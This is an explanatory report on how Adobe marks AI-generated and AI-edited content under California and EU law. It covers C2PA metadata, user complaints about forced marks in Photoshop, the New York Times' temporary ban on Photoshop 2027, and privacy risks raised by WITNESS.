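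Adobe has also published more about its models, though mainly about their training data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Firefly Video Model 2. The EU's AI Act requires these summaries, so they are poor evidence that the White House pledge changed Adobe's behavior. The sixth commitment also covers different information, namely what a model can do, where it falls short and what harm it might cause.

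The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, graded the image model's summary in July 2026. AIAL's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) calls the summary generally high-quality and gives it a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness. The section on private data sources scored much lower, at about 17% for transparency. This is a significant weakness for Adobe, which has long promoted Firefly as trained on licensed images.

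There is much less on red-teaming and safety evaluations. Adobe's *Strengthening product safeguards with AI*, from June 2026, describes an AI-powered testing system that found nearly 20 confirmed vulnerabilities in several products in one day. These were software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The article does not report whether Firefly can be made to produce abusive or deceptive images, which a red-teaming report on an image model would need to cover.

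Adobe says in a brochure for business customers that all its AI features, including those using other companies' models, go through an AI ethics review. It also says on its responsible AI page, last updated on 6 September 2026, that it evaluates every new AI feature before release. The page links to the two training-data summaries and more than a dozen security documents but lists no model card (a standard document on a model's abilities, limits and risks), safety evaluation or red-teaming report.

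## How marking AI content became a legal duty in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary commitments, including Adobe's, still stood because they were promises by companies and not part of the order, and the new administration never formally withdrew them. However, the Biden administration's plan to follow them with federal rules had ended. The binding rules on marking AI content came from California and the European Union instead.

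The pledge was to last only until regulations covered the same issues, so the fifth commitment arguably ended in August 2026, when both laws began to apply. A company could also argue that "regulations" in a White House document must mean federal regulations, in which case the pledge is still in effect. The distinction matters little in practice, because the laws require more than the pledge did in most respects.

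### The two laws

Adobe names the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act in an FAQ about its AI labels. California passed its act in 2024 and planned to apply it from 1 January 2026. An amending bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), delayed the start to 2 August 2026. On 30 September 2026, California enacted SB 1000, which rewrote many of the requirements and took effect immediately.

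The marking duty in Article 50 of the EU's act also applied from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A Firefly model released in the spring of 2026 would have had the extra four months, while one released in September would have needed to comply from its first day. Companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

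California requires a "latent disclosure", a mark that software can read but people don't see. SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) publishes in full, requires the mark to convey the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The company must also offer a free public tool for checking whether its own system made or changed a file.

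The EU's requirement is less detailed. Providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format, so others can detect that AI generated or manipulated the content. Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

Unlike the pledge, both laws carry penalties. California's law, as it stood in August, imposed a $5,000 penalty per violation and counted each further day as a new violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A single breach lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which Adobe could easily afford. The EU's maximum fine is a more serious threat. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Adobe's revenue is above $20 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be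 more than $600 million.

### The laws beside the fifth commitment

| | Fifth commitment | California, since 30 September 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Audio and visual | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| AI-edited content | Not mentioned | Covered, except minor modifications | Covered, except standard editing and insubstantial changes |
| Content nobody would mistake for reality | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
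| Strength of the mark | "Robust" | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible | Robust, as far as technically feasible |
| What the mark identifies | The service or model | Company, system, version, time, unique identifier, created or altered | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
| Checking tool | Tool or API for the company's own content | Free public tool for the company's own content | Others must be able to detect the mark |

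The treatment of edited content matters most for Adobe, because its customers mainly edit. The pledge allowed Adobe's rule that only wholly AI-generated pictures got automatic credentials, but the laws don't. Replacing a dog with a kitten using Generative Fill alters the photograph with AI and can't reasonably be called a "minor modification." SB 1000 limits that term to changes such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, and adjusting color or brightness.

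The version of California's law in force in August required the hidden mark only on content that an AI system had created, and SB 1000 added content that it had altered. Adobe had begun marking edited content before that change, probably because it expected both SB 1000 and the EU deadline. In the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the academics who chaired the EU's working group on marking called the California and EU rules aligned, so a single system for both made sense.

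Neither law makes Adobe put a visible label on a picture. California at first required companies to offer users one, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels suggest that everything without a label is authentic and everything with one is suspect, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). In the EU, people and organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must clearly disclose that they did, a duty that falls on Adobe's customers.

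### What Adobe changed in August 2026

Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* says the company introduced compulsory marking gradually during August 2026 in Creative Cloud (which includes Photoshop), Document Cloud, Firefly and its marketing software. Adobe's apps now attach C2PA metadata whenever someone uses generative AI to create or edit qualifying content, even if the model comes from another company. The change covers images, video, audio, documents and text, though the details vary by app. Adobe describes it by product and sets no geographic limit, so a photographer in Brazil should get the same metadata as one in California.

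Adobe says in the FAQ that its apps attach the metadata "in the background when required" and that the new laws don't allow anyone to disable it for qualifying content. Adobe doesn't add a visible label automatically, but it offers instructions for customers who want or need one.

The record gives more detail than the one Firefly used to attach. It can show whether AI generated the whole file or only modified it. This answers much of the earlier objection that retouched and invented photographs would look the same. Where Adobe's marketing apps support it, a picture assembled from several files also keeps the history of each file, which the old record omitted.

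Adobe's names are confusing. It now uses "C2PA metadata" for the compulsory record and "Content Credentials" for a separate, optional one, in which creators can include their name, social media accounts and edits. Both follow the C2PA standard. A user who switches off Content Credentials in Photoshop or Lightroom could reasonably expect a file with no C2PA data, but the file may still contain some.

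### Whether metadata is enough

Adobe calls the new metadata "durable", but it doesn't promise an invisible watermark in its FAQ or on its transparency page. This is a problem under California's standard, which requires a mark to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", because a screenshot is enough to lose metadata. ThioJoe, the forum user who had struggled with a forced credential in Photoshop, reported in April 2026 that deleting one header from a PNG file seemed to remove the credential. That was before the August rollout, but TechInformed noted that C2PA also accepts in its own explainer that people can remove provenance metadata.

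Adobe's best defense is that the law applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". Watermarks have weaknesses too, and Becker acknowledged that some marking methods can't yet withstand file compression or added noise. But Adobe already puts invisible watermarks on files in its Content Authenticity app and sells the technology to businesses. It would struggle to argue that it can't watermark Firefly's output, unless the cost or the slight loss of image quality counts as a technical obstacle.

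From 1 January 2027, California will also address the loss of metadata by requiring large online platforms to let users inspect provenance information on AI-generated content. Parsons asked Congress for a similar duty in 2023. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks. If platforms comply, Adobe's metadata should reach many more people than it did in the 2025 tests.

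### Files marked against the user's wishes

Some Photoshop users were complaining about unwanted marks before August. In June, ahweber (2026), in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports*, reported that every exported file contained a reference to Firefly, even when the user had not used AI and had switched credentials off. Another user who tried to reproduce the problem in Photoshop 27.8 could decline credentials even after using Generative Remove.

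Forum volunteers, not Adobe staff, answered with two plausible explanations. The first is that some ordinary-looking tools, such as Remove, can use Firefly unless the user changes a setting. The second is that Photoshop records the use of generative AI tools and does not analyze what is left in the file, so the record stays even if the user later deletes the result.

LiquidFractal, the artist who refuses to use Firefly, may have had a different problem. The artwork used a ready-made mockup with Smart Objects, which are files embedded in a Photoshop document. A volunteer asked whether LiquidFractal was sure where those files came from. The mark could have come with them, but nobody in the thread confirmed this.

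If these explanations are right, the marks recorded the file's history accurately but were misleading about the finished picture. ahweber compared this to putting a ball in a box and taking it out again, after which it would be wrong to say the box still has a ball in it. The analogy works against a label that reads "AI-generated", but less well against a record that AI was used during editing, because that remains true whatever the artist deletes afterwards.

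Adobe mostly tells people who want control over the mark that the law doesn't let it give them any. anoni.net's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) describes an exchange on Adobe's forum in which a Lightroom user complained that photos edited with Generative Remove kept the AI mark even with Content Credentials off. A moderator replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs. Adobe's FAQ refers people who find an unexpected label on social media to the platform's support pages, which won't help much if the platform has read Adobe's metadata correctly.

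The legal argument is sound as far as it goes, because a mark that anyone could switch off would be useless against deception. But the laws don't stop Adobe from warning users before a tool adds one. ahweber mainly complained that Photoshop gave no reason for the credential at export and didn't list the tools that trigger it. Volunteers pointed to a request, which had 158 votes by June, for one switch to disable all generative AI in Photoshop. That switch would give LiquidFractal most of what they wanted without removing any marks from AI content.

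### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

In November 2026, The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 or later updates on its assignments. According to *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026), the email came from Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, a photo department deputy. A Times spokesperson confirmed it to The Verge and PetaPixel, which reported it on 24 November. The restriction is temporary and doesn't apply to the photographers' other work.

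The email warned that features in the new version use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and that the resulting metadata could identify photographs as AI-generated. anoni.net presents the labels as the reason for the restriction, while Editor & Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns* emphasizes that AI could affect images without the user noticing. These are different problems. If Photoshop has invented part of a news photograph, the metadata correctly discloses this, and the Times should be worried about the tool. But a label could also make a whole picture look fake to readers when the photographer has only removed a speck of dust, which may be a harmless edit.

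Photoshop 2027 makes such accidents easier. Its Remove tool, for instance, can now detect and erase an object's shadow and reflection along with the object. The Verge reported that it isn't always clear which Adobe tools use AI, and Adobe had not answered its questions when the story appeared. Adobe's FAQ excludes "traditional AI-powered features" from marking, but photographers on deadline need to know which features those are.

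The site anoni.net pointed out that going back to Photoshop 2026 satisfies the Times but doesn't guarantee an unmarked file, because Adobe has been adding the metadata to its apps since August. The photographer would still have to avoid the generative tools.

### Whether the record can expose people

The human rights group WITNESS supports AI transparency rules but has warned that provenance data can endanger the people who make or share a file. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a scenario from WITNESS's report on C2PA. In it, a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email and country when she installs her editing software, which attaches her account details to every export by default. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization, but the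 file includes her name.

The scenario doesn't name the software, and the defaults it describes differ from those Adobe documents. The listed contents of Adobe's compulsory metadata don't include the user's name, which belongs to the optional record. Publishing that record to Adobe's cloud increases the exposure because, as Adobe warns in its Lightroom instructions, the record may appear when people search for similar-looking content.

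WITNESS's second concern applies more directly to Adobe. Times, locations and device details can identify someone when an investigator compares them across many files, even if no single file does. Adobe's compulsory record contains a time and an identifier that can distinguish each use of generative AI. If Adobe can link those identifiers to customer accounts, a government could demand that it reveal the link. Adobe can't leave out the time or the identifier, because California requires both.

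SB 1000 limits some of the danger. A company's checking tool generally can't reveal personal information found in a file unless the person it identifies has expressly agreed, after a warning that they can't retract it from copies already in circulation. The company also can't keep more personal information about the tool's users than the law strictly requires, which addresses WITNESS's worry that checking a file could itself create a record of who checked it. But these rules bind only the company that runs the tool, so they don't protect the filmmaker from someone who opens her file with other software and reads her name.
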